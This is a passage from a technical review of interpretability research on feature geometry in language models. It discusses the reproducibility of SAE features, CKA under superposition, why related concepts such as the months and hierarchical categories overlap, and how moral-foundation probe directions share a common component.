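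Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features arise in this way, because the unstable features from different SAEs span similar subspaces. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because those subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size. More convincingly, a classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their decoder vectors worked almost as well on another SAE, so unstable features tend to lie in particular regions of the space.

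High match scores can also mislead if the SAEs share their starting weights. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that the decoder vectors of a trained SAE for Pythia-160M still had an average matched cosine of 0.895 with their random starting values. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Features from different Gemma Scope SAEs may therefore match partly because they had the same starting weights.

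Even when the starting weights differ, two features with a high decoder cosine can have different effects. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the later layers acted as a fixed linear map, the similarity between the effects of removing two features would equal their co-activation times the cosine between their decoder vectors after the map. Two features with identical decoder vectors and a co-activation of 0.2 would then have an effect similarity of only 0.2. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore suggests reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the model's output, as well as how many have a high decoder cosine.

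The choice between matching features by decoder vectors and matching them by activation patterns matters less for comparing training methods. For SAEs on an image model, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that both gave the same ranking of methods.

### SAEs with random directions

Differences between seeds would matter less if high scores on standard tests showed that an SAE had found the network's own directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this by restricting how parts of an SAE could learn. In one version, the decoder vectors kept their random starting values throughout training. In another, each vector could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The table shows results for SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

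| Test | Fully trained | With restricted decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|
| share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 near the start, 0.58 frozen |
| accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 near the start |
| classification with the single best feature | 0.70 | 0.70 frozen |
| editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.73 near the start, 0.57 to 0.62 frozen |

The fully frozen SAE matched the trained one only on classification, where chance is 0.5. It was much worse at reconstruction and editing, so learning the directions helps. The softer version came close to the trained SAE on every test with a result for it in the table.

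A cosine of 0.8 allows up to 36% of a vector's squared length to come from training, which is still too little to recover most directions accurately. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 uniformly random directions to a given target typically has a cosine of about 0.09. Rotating that direction towards the target as far as the rule allows raises the cosine to 0.67, which is below the usual threshold for a match. An SAE can therefore do well on these tests without containing a close match for most of the network's feature directions.

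Korznikov and colleagues found a larger gap on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. They built the data from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with some features much more frequent than others. Four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all frequent ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally frequent, it recovered 99.9%.

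Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs which choose features one at a time, like Vompa's step-by-step encoder, can improve their reconstructions by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true features.

These results limit what we can conclude from the angles between features in a single SAE. In the fully frozen version, training has no influence on the angles, yet the best features classify texts as well as trained ones. A plausible description and a good benchmark score are therefore not enough reason to interpret the cosine between two features. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. The close neighbours in Gemma Scope also show that trained directions aren't simply random.

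A better check is to train several SAEs from different starting weights, find the features that recur in all of them, and compare the angles between those features across SAEs. If the features for "French" and "legal text" have a cosine of 0.3 every time, the overlap is not due to the random start. Computing the same angle from difference-in-means vectors would provide a further check that doesn't depend on SAE training.

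### Comparing models through their tables of cosines

Cosines between features from different models have no meaning by themselves. The activation spaces may have different numbers of dimensions, and even if they match, the first coordinate in one model doesn't correspond to the first in the other. We can instead compare how each model arranges the same set of concepts. We compute the cosine between every pair of concepts within each model and then correlate the two tables, leaving out the diagonals.

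Scherbakov and colleagues did this for their 1,036 concept pairs in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which gives 536,130 distinct cosines per model. They also compared the tables row by row, where each row contains one concept's cosines with the other 1,035. The rank correlation between the same concept's rows in two models had a median of 0.987. The least reproducible concepts were procedural, such as "exact closed-form solution" at 0.868, compared with above 0.994 for "active listening".

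Sampling noise is unlikely to affect these figures much, because each vector came from 1,000 stories with the concept and 1,000 with its opposite. Even the closest neighbours were distinguishable. Warmth and empathy had a cosine of 0.943 in Qwen, but every concept's distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

The tables may also agree because all three models read the same stories, and so the same wording. Word counts alone could distinguish stories with a concept from stories with its opposite, with a median score of 0.986 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concepts, and eight of the ten vectors kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original. This rules out dependence on a few words but not on vocabulary more broadly. One could test for that broader dependence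 by computing the same table of cosines from word counts and correlating it with the models' tables, or by giving each model different stories.

Second, a few broad distinctions account for much of the table. In Qwen, four components contain half of the total squared length of the 1,036 vectors, and the largest separates good from bad conduct. Models that share these distinctions will have highly correlated tables even if they differ in the details. Removing the leading components before correlating the tables would test whether the finer structure also matches.

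Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that researchers can use one of these models in place of the others to answer broad questions about which concepts are neighbours. That seems reasonable for these three models, which are similar in size. However, a concept vector promotes mostly different words in each model. The 20 words that a vector promoted most had an average overlap of 0.028 between models, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists.

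### Why superposition lowers CKA

Researchers often compare networks without identifying any features. The common linear form of centred kernel alignment (CKA) runs both networks on the same inputs and, for each network, computes the dot product between the centred activations for every pair of inputs. It then treats each network's table of dot products as one long vector and takes the cosine between the two vectors. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is similar but correlates the tables.

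Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that both scores can be low for two networks that represent exactly the same features. Suppose each network's activation is $h = W\alpha$, as in the toy models of superposition, with its feature directions as the columns of $W$. The dot product of the activations for inputs $s$ and $t$ is then

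$$h_s \cdot h_t = \alpha_s^\top G\, \alpha_t, \qquad G = W^\top W$$

The strengths are the same in both networks, but the Gram matrices $G$ may differ. If the strengths are uncorrelated, average zero and have equal variance, then with many inputs both CKA and RSA approach the cosine between the two Gram matrices:

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i,j} G^A_{ij}\,G^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (G^A_{ij})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (G^B_{ij})^2}}$$

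For example, suppose two networks each store the same three features in a plane. In network A, the features are 120 degrees apart, so all three cosines are -0.5. In network B, features 1 and 2 point in opposite directions, and feature 3 is at right angles to both. The diagonals contribute 3 to the numerator, and the pair of features 1 and 2 contributes 2 × (-0.5) × (-1) = 1. The sums of squares are 4.5 and 5, so CKA is $4/\sqrt{4.5 \times 5}$, or about 0.84, rather than 1, even though the networks store the same features.

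The effect grows with the number of features per dimension. Take $m$ random directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, chosen independently for each network. The diagonals of the Gram matrices agree and contribute $m$ to the numerator. The other entries are unrelated, so their products average zero. But they still add to the denominator, because there are $m(m-1)$ of them with a mean square of $1/d$. The score is therefore about

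$$\frac{m}{m + m(m-1)/d} = \frac{d}{d + m - 1}$$

| Features per dimension | Approximate CKA for identical features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 244 (a million features in 4,096 dimensions) | 0.004 |

The score falls because interference differs between the networks. The features may still be recoverable if few are active at once, so no information need be lost. Liu and colleagues found in simulations that, as a result, two networks with only some features in common can score higher than two networks with identical features if the second pair has fewer dimensions to store them in.

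Liu and colleagues recommend comparing recovered features instead of raw activations. In simulations, SAEs trained only on the activations restored much of the lost similarity, as long as there were enough dimensions to recover the features. They also tested pairs of the image models DINO and CLIP. For most pairs and layers, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did.

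The result for real models is weak evidence of superposition, because the SAEs might have done better than raw activations even without it. Liu and colleagues trained each pair of SAEs partly to reconstruct one model's activations from the other model's features, which is close to what the test measures. The SAEs also had twice as many features as the activations had dimensions, and they could learn nonlinear relations that a linear prediction from raw activations can't capture.

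The very low scores in the table also depend on the two networks arranging their features independently. The 1,036 concepts of Scherbakov and colleagues are arranged in nearly the same way in all three models, at least when the models are given the same stories. When arrangements match, overlaps between related concepts add to the numerator of CKA as well as the denominator, so CKA between real networks needn't fall as far as it does for random directions.

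## Why related features are not orthogonal

Related features cluster. The vectors for warmth and empathy that Scherbakov and colleagues computed in Qwen3-8B had a cosine of 0.943, and the months of the year lie in order around a circle. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that overlap between features only causes harmful interference, because training should then spread feature directions as far apart as the space allows.

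### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap can be useful when features tend to occur together. The smallest case is again two features sharing one dimension, which pointed in opposite directions in the toy models. Suppose they instead point in the same direction, each with length 0.71. The table shows both readouts after the ReLU, with no bias.

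| Features present | Opposite directions, length 1 | Same direction, length 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| first only | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| second only | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| both | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two features have opposite directions, there is error only when both are present, and the total squared error is then 2. If they share a direction, the error is 0.5 when exactly one is present and zero otherwise. The shared direction therefore has the lower expected error if inputs with both features are more than a quarter as common as inputs with exactly one.

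Each feature's readout is its own signal, $\|w_i\|^2\alpha_i$, plus interference from the other features. When both features are present and share a direction, each one's signal is only 0.5, and interference from the other adds the remaining 0.5.

The same thing can happen with thousands of features if their strengths, measured from their averages, vary along at most $d$ principal components. A linear autoencoder with $d$ dimensions can then reconstruct those strengths perfectly, and the interference on feature $i$ equals the amount missing from its signal, $(1 - \|w_i\|^2)\,\alpha_i$. Real data fit this description only approximately. The remaining variation causes errors, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of them.

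Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours projecting features onto their principal components. A network that stores $m$ features by filtering out interference needs directions of length close to 1, so their squared lengths add up to about $m$. If it projects onto $d$ principal components, $W^\top W$ has $d$ eigenvalues of 1 and the rest are 0, so the squared lengths on its diagonal add up to $d$. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 1,000. The smaller total is worthwhile only if those $d$ components account for most of the variation.

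### Twelve features on a ring

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 12 features arranged in a ring, like the months. Each input started from a random point on the ring, and features near that point were more likely to be present. A linear autoencoder always used the leading principal components, which produced a circular pattern of overlaps.

The autoencoder with a ReLU learned the same circular pattern when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it instead arranged the features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Six dimensions are just enough for six such pairs with no interference between pairs. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own orthogonal direction. The correlations in the data were the same throughout, so the angles between features depend on the number of dimensions as well as on the correlations.

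### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after discarding function words. Each input records which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, ignoring order and repetition. The autoencoder has the same form as the toy model with a ReLU. Every word is a feature, so the true features and their directions are known.

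In these texts, January occurs with December and February more often than with August. With 1,000 dimensions, the learned directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they occur with. Mentioning December raises the readout for "Christmas", but the contributions from all 12 months nearly cancel, so a text that mentions every month doesn't produce a false "Christmas".

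A linear readout explained 98% of the variance of the months, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. The overlap therefore did little harm, but the evidence that it helped comes from rarer words. The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. On real passages, the autoencoder explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. The other words improved the readout in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles".

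However, such a readout partly measures how likely a word is in its context. "Christmas" on its own gave a readout of only about 0.2. The negative bias that prevents false positives in texts about December also weakens the readout when "Christmas" appears in an unexpected context.

Clustering depended on the autoencoder's width. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. As the width increased, the months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped in order, so overlap can differ between groups in the same model. Words clustered by meaning even when the autoencoder reconstructed them poorly, so a feature can have sensible neighbours even if the network doesn't store it accurately.

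It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words it had already seen, which is almost the autoencoder's task.

### The circle of months from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically for word embeddings such as word2vec. These learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If the embeddings have enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors is approximately

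$$w_i \cdot w_j = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur together and $P_iP_j$ is what it would be if they were independent. Words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts have a dot product of 0. Words that do so twice as often as chance predicts have a dot product of 0.67. In these embeddings, then, orthogonality means statistical independence.

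How strongly two months co-occur in text depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. When the values in a table depend only on distance around a ring, its principal components are sine and cosine waves around that ring. Co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, so the slowest waves, with one cycle per year, account for the most variance. Plotting the months on that sine and cosine gives a circle, and faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and in the internal activations of a large language model.

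Even after every entry for a pair of months was deleted from the co-occurrence table, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months (excluding the ambiguous "May") in a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal, and the months' co-occurrence with those words was enough to recover the order. Two features can therefore have a high cosine because they occur in similar contexts, even if they never occur together.

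Similar shapes can also arise without correlations in the data, when a task requires a coordinate. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say in which direction one US city lies from another. No pair of cities appeared twice, so the data contained no correlations between them. The city vectors still encoded the cities' locations, and a linear probe explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

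### Why unrelated concepts are nearly orthogonal

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, link independence to orthogonality in models that predict the next token. In their simplified account of language, a text settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a", for example, settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female. The argument has four steps:

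1. Take two independent concepts, such as gender and language, and two texts that leave gender open. The texts differ only in that the second also settles the language of the next word.
2. Language carries no information about gender, so a well-trained model gives the same log odds for gender after both texts.
3. Since log odds are dot products with unembedding differences, subtracting one from the other gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1) \cdot (\gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}}) = 0$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the final activations for the two texts. The language direction among activations is therefore orthogonal to the gender direction among unembedding vectors.
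4. Gradient descent tends to align each concept's direction among activations with its direction among unembedding vectors. If the two match, the unembedding directions for gender and language are orthogonal to each other.

This could explain why the ordinary dot product already made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2. The last step of the argument is the weakest, because Jiang and colleagues proved it only for a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two kinds of direction was 0.97 to 0.99. In LLaMA-2, the two directions for the same concept were better aligned than directions for different concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

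With enough dimensions, the simulated models learned nearly orthogonal directions for dependent concepts as well, so independence may not be necessary for near-orthogonality. The 12 features on a ring also had nearly orthogonal directions once each could have its own dimension.

### Animal, mammal and dog

Nested concepts can't vary independently, because every dog is a mammal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that the vectors for nested concepts overlap, while what each level adds is orthogonal to the level above. Steering towards "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favouring dogs over birds. The animal vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word, and so a dot product of zero with the difference between any two of them. The following vectors have this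 structure:

| Concept | Vector | What it adds to its parent |
|---|---|---|
| animal | (2, 0, 0, 0) | |
| mammal | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| dog | (2, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| bird | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The cosine is 0.89 between animal and mammal, 0.82 between animal and dog, and 0.80 between mammal and bird. Yet each vector in the last column is orthogonal to the parent's vector. If the word vectors for "dog" and "bird" are those in the table, adding the animal vector to an activation raises both words' scores by 4.

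Park and colleagues tested the prediction on the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B. They took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories, and estimated a vector for each category from its words. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0 under the causal inner product, as predicted, but not under the ordinary dot product.

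A dot product near zero can also come from the estimation method. Suppose six unrelated words have orthogonal vectors of length 1, and a category's vector is the mean of its word vectors. Let the parent category contain all six words and the child three of them. The dot product of the child and parent vectors is 3 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/6. The parent's squared length is 6 × 1/36, which is also 1/6. The difference between the child and parent vectors is therefore exactly orthogonal to the parent vector, even though the categories are arbitrary groups of words.

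Park and colleagues found this effect when they shuffled the word vectors. To remove it, they estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words. The cosines for shuffled vectors fell to around -0.2, while those for real vectors stayed near 0. This shows that the words in a real category share a direction that doesn't depend on the sample. The near-zero cosines are weaker evidence of orthogonality. If the category vectors are means, the parent's vector is the weighted average of its children's vectors. The differences between children and parent therefore average to zero, as do their dot products with the parent, so only the small spread around zero is informative.

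Another control replaced each parent with a random category, which gave cosines far from 0. This is expected because subtracting an unrelated vector from the child gives a difference that includes the negative of that vector. If the two vectors are orthogonal and of equal length, the cosine between the subtracted vector and the difference is -0.71.

The cosines between siblings are more informative. Categories with the same parent, such as mammals and birds, overlapped in the real vectors but were nearly orthogonal in the shuffled ones. A shared parent doesn't guarantee overlap. For example, (1, 1) and (1, -1) both contain the parent vector (1, 0), but their cosine is 0. A shared parent may also explain the overlap between joy and sadness. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* described the two as nearly orthogonal, but Kiho Park replied that the plot behind this claim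 did not include an estimated vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park obtained a cosine of 0.22, which is plausible for two emotions.

In a steering test, Park and colleagues added the plant-to-animal direction to the final activation. On average, this raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 and lowered the log odds of reptile words against mammal words by only 0.06. But the changes for individual pairs of reptile and mammal words had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the direction still affected many of them.

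The method has the same limits as the group's earlier work on the causal inner product. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method excludes names such as "Babe Ruth" because it requires single-token words.

### Hierarchies from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the same pattern without assuming anything about steering. They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy occur together more often. On average, the co-occurrence measure from the formula above falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted curve implies these cosines:

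| Pair | Steps apart | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| animal and bird | 1 | 0.29 |
| bird and fish | 2 | 0.08 |
| bird and plant | 3 | 0.02 |
| bird and flower | 4 | 0.01 |

Nava and Wyart proved that the principal components of such a table separate the tree's branches in order, from coarse divisions to fine ones. In the organism example, the first component has the same sign for every word. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Coarse divisions come first because they involve more words. Across many trees sampled from WordNet, the leading components of both word2vec and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled vectors did.

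They also repeated Park and colleagues' test on vectors built only from the fitted curve. The difference between child and parent was again nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal to the parent, even though these vectors contained no noise. Pairwise word counts can therefore produce near-orthogonality between levels, so it is not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that function does not drive this organisation. Their results show that co-occurrence is enough to produce it in word embeddings, where the theory applies directly, but do not rule out that training a transformer also favours it because it is useful. The experiment on months tested the supposed cause more directly by deleting entries from the co-occurrence table, but it also used word embeddings.

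Word co-occurrence counts can't fully determine the angles between activations in a language model, because they give each word only one vector. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares activations for the same word in different prompts, such as one about its category and one about the feelings it evokes. Changing the prompt moved the activations for different words in different directions, and the leading principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in these shifts. The paper also reports that co-occurrence can't account for the similarity between different models' arrangements of concepts, and that this similarity collapsed after scrambling the context.

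### Finding the cause of a positive cosine

If noise and shared baselines can't explain a positive cosine, there are at least four other possibilities.

| Possible cause | Example | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| co-occurrence | "December" and "Christmas" | the cosine changes after retraining on text with different co-occurrence |
| shared meaning | mammal and bird | the cosine exceeds that of unrelated pairs with similar co-occurrence |
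| compression | months in a narrow autoencoder | the cosine falls when the same data are stored in more dimensions |
| a coordinate that the task needs | cities on a map | the pattern appears without correlations, and removing the coordinate directions harms performance |

Several causes can act together. In the ring experiment, correlations between features determined which ones overlapped in the narrow autoencoders, but the features overlapped in this way only because the autoencoders had too few dimensions. A high correlation between cosines and co-occurrence counts would therefore not rule out compression as a cause.

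Meaning and co-occurrence are the hardest to separate, because words with related meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" may seldom occur in the same sentence, yet both occur near "cushion". A fair comparison would match related and unrelated pairs on how often they occur together and on the similarity of their rows in the co-occurrence table. If the related pairs still had higher cosines, pairwise counts would not fully explain the difference.

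To test for compression, one could train small models on the same text, varying only their width, and compare the cosines between related features in each model with that model's baseline for unrelated features.

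## Using projections to find what features share

A cosine measures how much two directions overlap, and projection can help identify what the overlap consists of. In the earlier example of nested categories, mammal was (2, 1, 0, 0) and bird was (2, 0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.80. Projecting either one onto the animal direction, (1, 0, 0, 0), gives (2, 0, 0, 0). The remainders, (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), are orthogonal, so the animal direction accounts for all of the overlap.

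In general, if $u$, $v$ and an axis $a$ all have length 1, removing the axis from both directions leaves remainders whose cosine is

$$\frac{u \cdot v - (u \cdot a)(v \cdot a)}{\sqrt{1-(u \cdot a)^2}\,\sqrt{1-(v \cdot a)^2}}$$

Suppose $u$ and $v$ have a cosine of 0.5. If each has a cosine of 0.7 with the axis, the remainders have a cosine of 0.02, and the axis explains nearly all the overlap. If each has a cosine of 0.3 with the axis, the remainders have a cosine of 0.45, so $u$ and $v$ must have something else in common.

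### Choosing what to project onto

Sometimes the axis to test is obvious, like "animal". Otherwise, researchers can project onto the mean of the directions, their leading principal components, or the span of other features, which contains every weighted sum of those features' directions. Unrelated directions also have some of their squared length along each of these, so each has its own baseline. The table gives these baselines for $k$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions.

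| Project onto | What it can find | Average share of squared length if the directions are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| an axis chosen in advance | whether a suspected property explains the overlap | $1/d$ |
| the mean of the $k$ directions | a component common to all of them | about $1/k$ |
| their first principal component, without subtracting the mean | the strongest common axis, even if some directions lack it | slightly above $1/k$ |
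| the span of $n$ other directions | whether a feature is a combination of others | $n/d$ |

The second and third baselines are large for small sets because each direction helps to determine the axis it is then compared with.

### From a modest cosine to a strong common part

Let $s$ be the sum of $k$ directions of length 1, and let $\bar c$ be their mean pairwise cosine. The squared length of $s$ is the sum of all the entries of the Gram matrix, which has $k$ ones on the diagonal and $k(k-1)$ other entries that average $\bar c$:

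$$\|s\|^2 = k + k(k-1)\bar c$$

The mean of the directions points the same way as $s$. Averaging the cosines between the directions and $s$ gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \frac{\phi_i \cdot s}{\|s\|} = \frac{\|s\|}{k} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\bar c}{k}}$$

For six directions with a mean cosine of 0.26, this is $\sqrt{2.3/6}$, or 0.62. Even six orthogonal directions would give $\sqrt{1/6}$, or 0.41, because each contributes a sixth of the sum.

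Comparing each direction with the mean of the other five removes this bias. If all the pairwise cosines equal $\bar c$, the leave-one-out cosine is

$$\frac{(k-1)\bar c}{\sqrt{(k-1)+(k-1)(k-2)\bar c}}$$

For a mean cosine of 0.26, the leave-one-out value is $1.3/\sqrt{10.2}$, or 0.41, and for orthogonal directions it is 0. It is a coincidence that 0.41 appears in both calculations. The leave-one-out value still understates the common part somewhat, because the mean of five directions also includes what is specific to each of them. If every direction consists of one common component plus a part orthogonal to everything else, its cosine with the common component is $\sqrt{0.26}$, or 0.51.

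The first principal component adds no independent evidence here. If all the cosines are equal and the mean is not subtracted, its share of the total squared length is $(1+(k-1)\bar c)/k$, which is the square of the 0.62 above.

Subtracting the mean before computing principal components can remove the direction that the vectors share. The vectors (3, 2), (3, 0) and (3, -2) have (3, 0) in common. Once that is subtracted, the only remaining component is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to it. In a real case from *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the leading component of centred activations, averaged separately for each question, had a cosine of only 0.04 to 0.12 with the concept's usual steering vector. It captured how the questions differed, and steering with it did not produce the behaviour.

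### Six moral foundations

In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, asked whether a language model represents these as one general "moral" direction, six unrelated directions, or something in between.

The main experiment used OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 2,048-dimensional activations. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 moral sentences and 32 neutral ones, each matched to a moral sentence in length, structure and topic. Each of the six probes reached 100% accuracy on the few held-out sentences in at least one layer. At layer 7, the pairwise cosine similarities between the probes' weight vectors ranged from 0.19 (care and authority) to 0.33 (loyalty and authority), with a mean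 of 0.26.

Two control experiments help interpret the 0.26. The first used the same procedure for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The second also used non-moral concepts but compared them all with one shared pool of 40 neutral sentences. The table also gives the common part that the formulas above imply.

| Six probe directions | Mean cosine | Cosine with their own mean | Cosine with the mean of the other five |
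|---|---|---|---|
| non-moral, separate matched sentences | 0.013 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| moral, separate matched sentences | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| non-moral, one shared neutral pool | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

With a shared pool of neutral sentences, unrelated concepts overlapped twice as much as the moral foundations, which is about what the earlier calculation for shared baselines suggests. A cosine of 0.26 would have meant little if the moral probes had used such a pool. With separate neutral sentences, the non-moral concepts had almost no overlap, so the procedure alone doesn't produce 0.26. Resampling the training pairs gave a difference of 0.20 to 0.24 between the moral and non-moral means.

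It is less clear that the common part is moral. The non-moral control concepts come from six different areas of language, so there was little reason to expect them to overlap. Six concepts from one family, such as six kinds of sport, might overlap as much as the moral ones do. Moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged. Sentiment was the only emotional concept among the controls, and one concept can't reveal an axis that emotional concepts share. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a set of emotional, non-moral concepts as the next control but has not run it.

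The low pairwise cosines are evidence that the six directions don't collapse into one. The study also presents as proof that the directions need five principal components to cover 90% of their variance, but this doesn't rule out collapse. The calculation first subtracts the mean, which leaves only the differences between the directions, so six directions that all had cosines of 0.95 with one another would also need five components.

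Related models gave similar values, which supports the main result. The mean cosine was 0.19 to 0.24 across the layers of OLMo-2 7B, and 0.22 to 0.29 in a third model from the same developer. In the 1B model, it was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, and then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, while the probes' accuracy hardly changed. The common part therefore formed early, and the foundations later became slightly more distinct.

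A replication with different texts is less convincing. Reblitz-Richardson took five published vignettes for each foundation and computed difference-in-means vectors for the 7B model. Their mean cosine was 0.42 to 0.62, but all six vectors used the same neutral baseline. The vectors for the same foundation from the two datasets had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. A general moral component would make these cosines positive even if the vectors shared nothing specific to each foundation. Cosines between different foundations across the two datasets would show whether they do.

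The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The cosines showed no sign of this grouping. However, there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have had a p-value of 0.10.

### Features as combinations of other features

A feature can be a combination of others without being close to any of them. Suppose a "blue square" feature combines orthogonal directions for "blue" and "square" equally. Like the "lion" feature in the earlier absorption example, it has a cosine of 0.71 with each direction, yet it lies entirely in the plane they span. With four equal orthogonal components, each cosine would be only 0.5.

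If the components themselves overlap, adding up the squared cosines counts the shared part twice. For a direction with cosines $p$ and $q$ with two components whose own cosine is $c$, the share of its squared length in their plane is

$$S = \frac{p^2 + q^2 - 2pqc}{1-c^2}$$

With $p = q = 0.3$ and $c = 0.26$, $S$ is 0.14, while the squared cosines add up to 0.18.

In a large SAE, the other features usually span the whole activation space, so projecting a feature onto their span just returns the feature. Researchers therefore limit how many features can be combined to approximate each one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trains a second, smaller SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of an SAE for GPT-2. Using about four of its 2,304 directions per decoder vector, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the vectors' variance, so many of the SAE's features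 share components. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of the variance of random vectors in 768 dimensions, although a trained dictionary would do somewhat better even on random data.

This share depends on how the SAE was trained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance for one standard design and 42% for SAEs trained with nested dictionaries of increasing size. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained a main SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalised the main SAE whenever its decoder vectors were easy for the meta-SAE to rebuild.

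### Moral dilemmas as combinations of foundations

Reblitz-Richardson used the same kind of projection to test whether a moral dilemma is a combination of the two foundations in conflict. In one example, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. Each of the 15 pairs of foundations had 20 dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each pair to distinguish its dilemmas from matched neutral sentences, then projected the probe's direction onto the plane spanned by the two foundations' directions.

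| Plane | Share of the dilemma direction's squared length |
|---|---|
| its own two foundations | 0.118 |
| two foundations not in the dilemma | 0.044 |
| random plane | 0.001 |

The random plane is too lenient a baseline because all the moral directions have a common part. The share is 118 times as large as the random plane's, but only 2.7 times as large as the share for mismatched foundations. These figures are inflated because they come from the layer where each pair scored highest. Averaged over all layers, the share was 0.091 for matching foundations and 0.039 for mismatched ones, and the difference was still clearly above zero.

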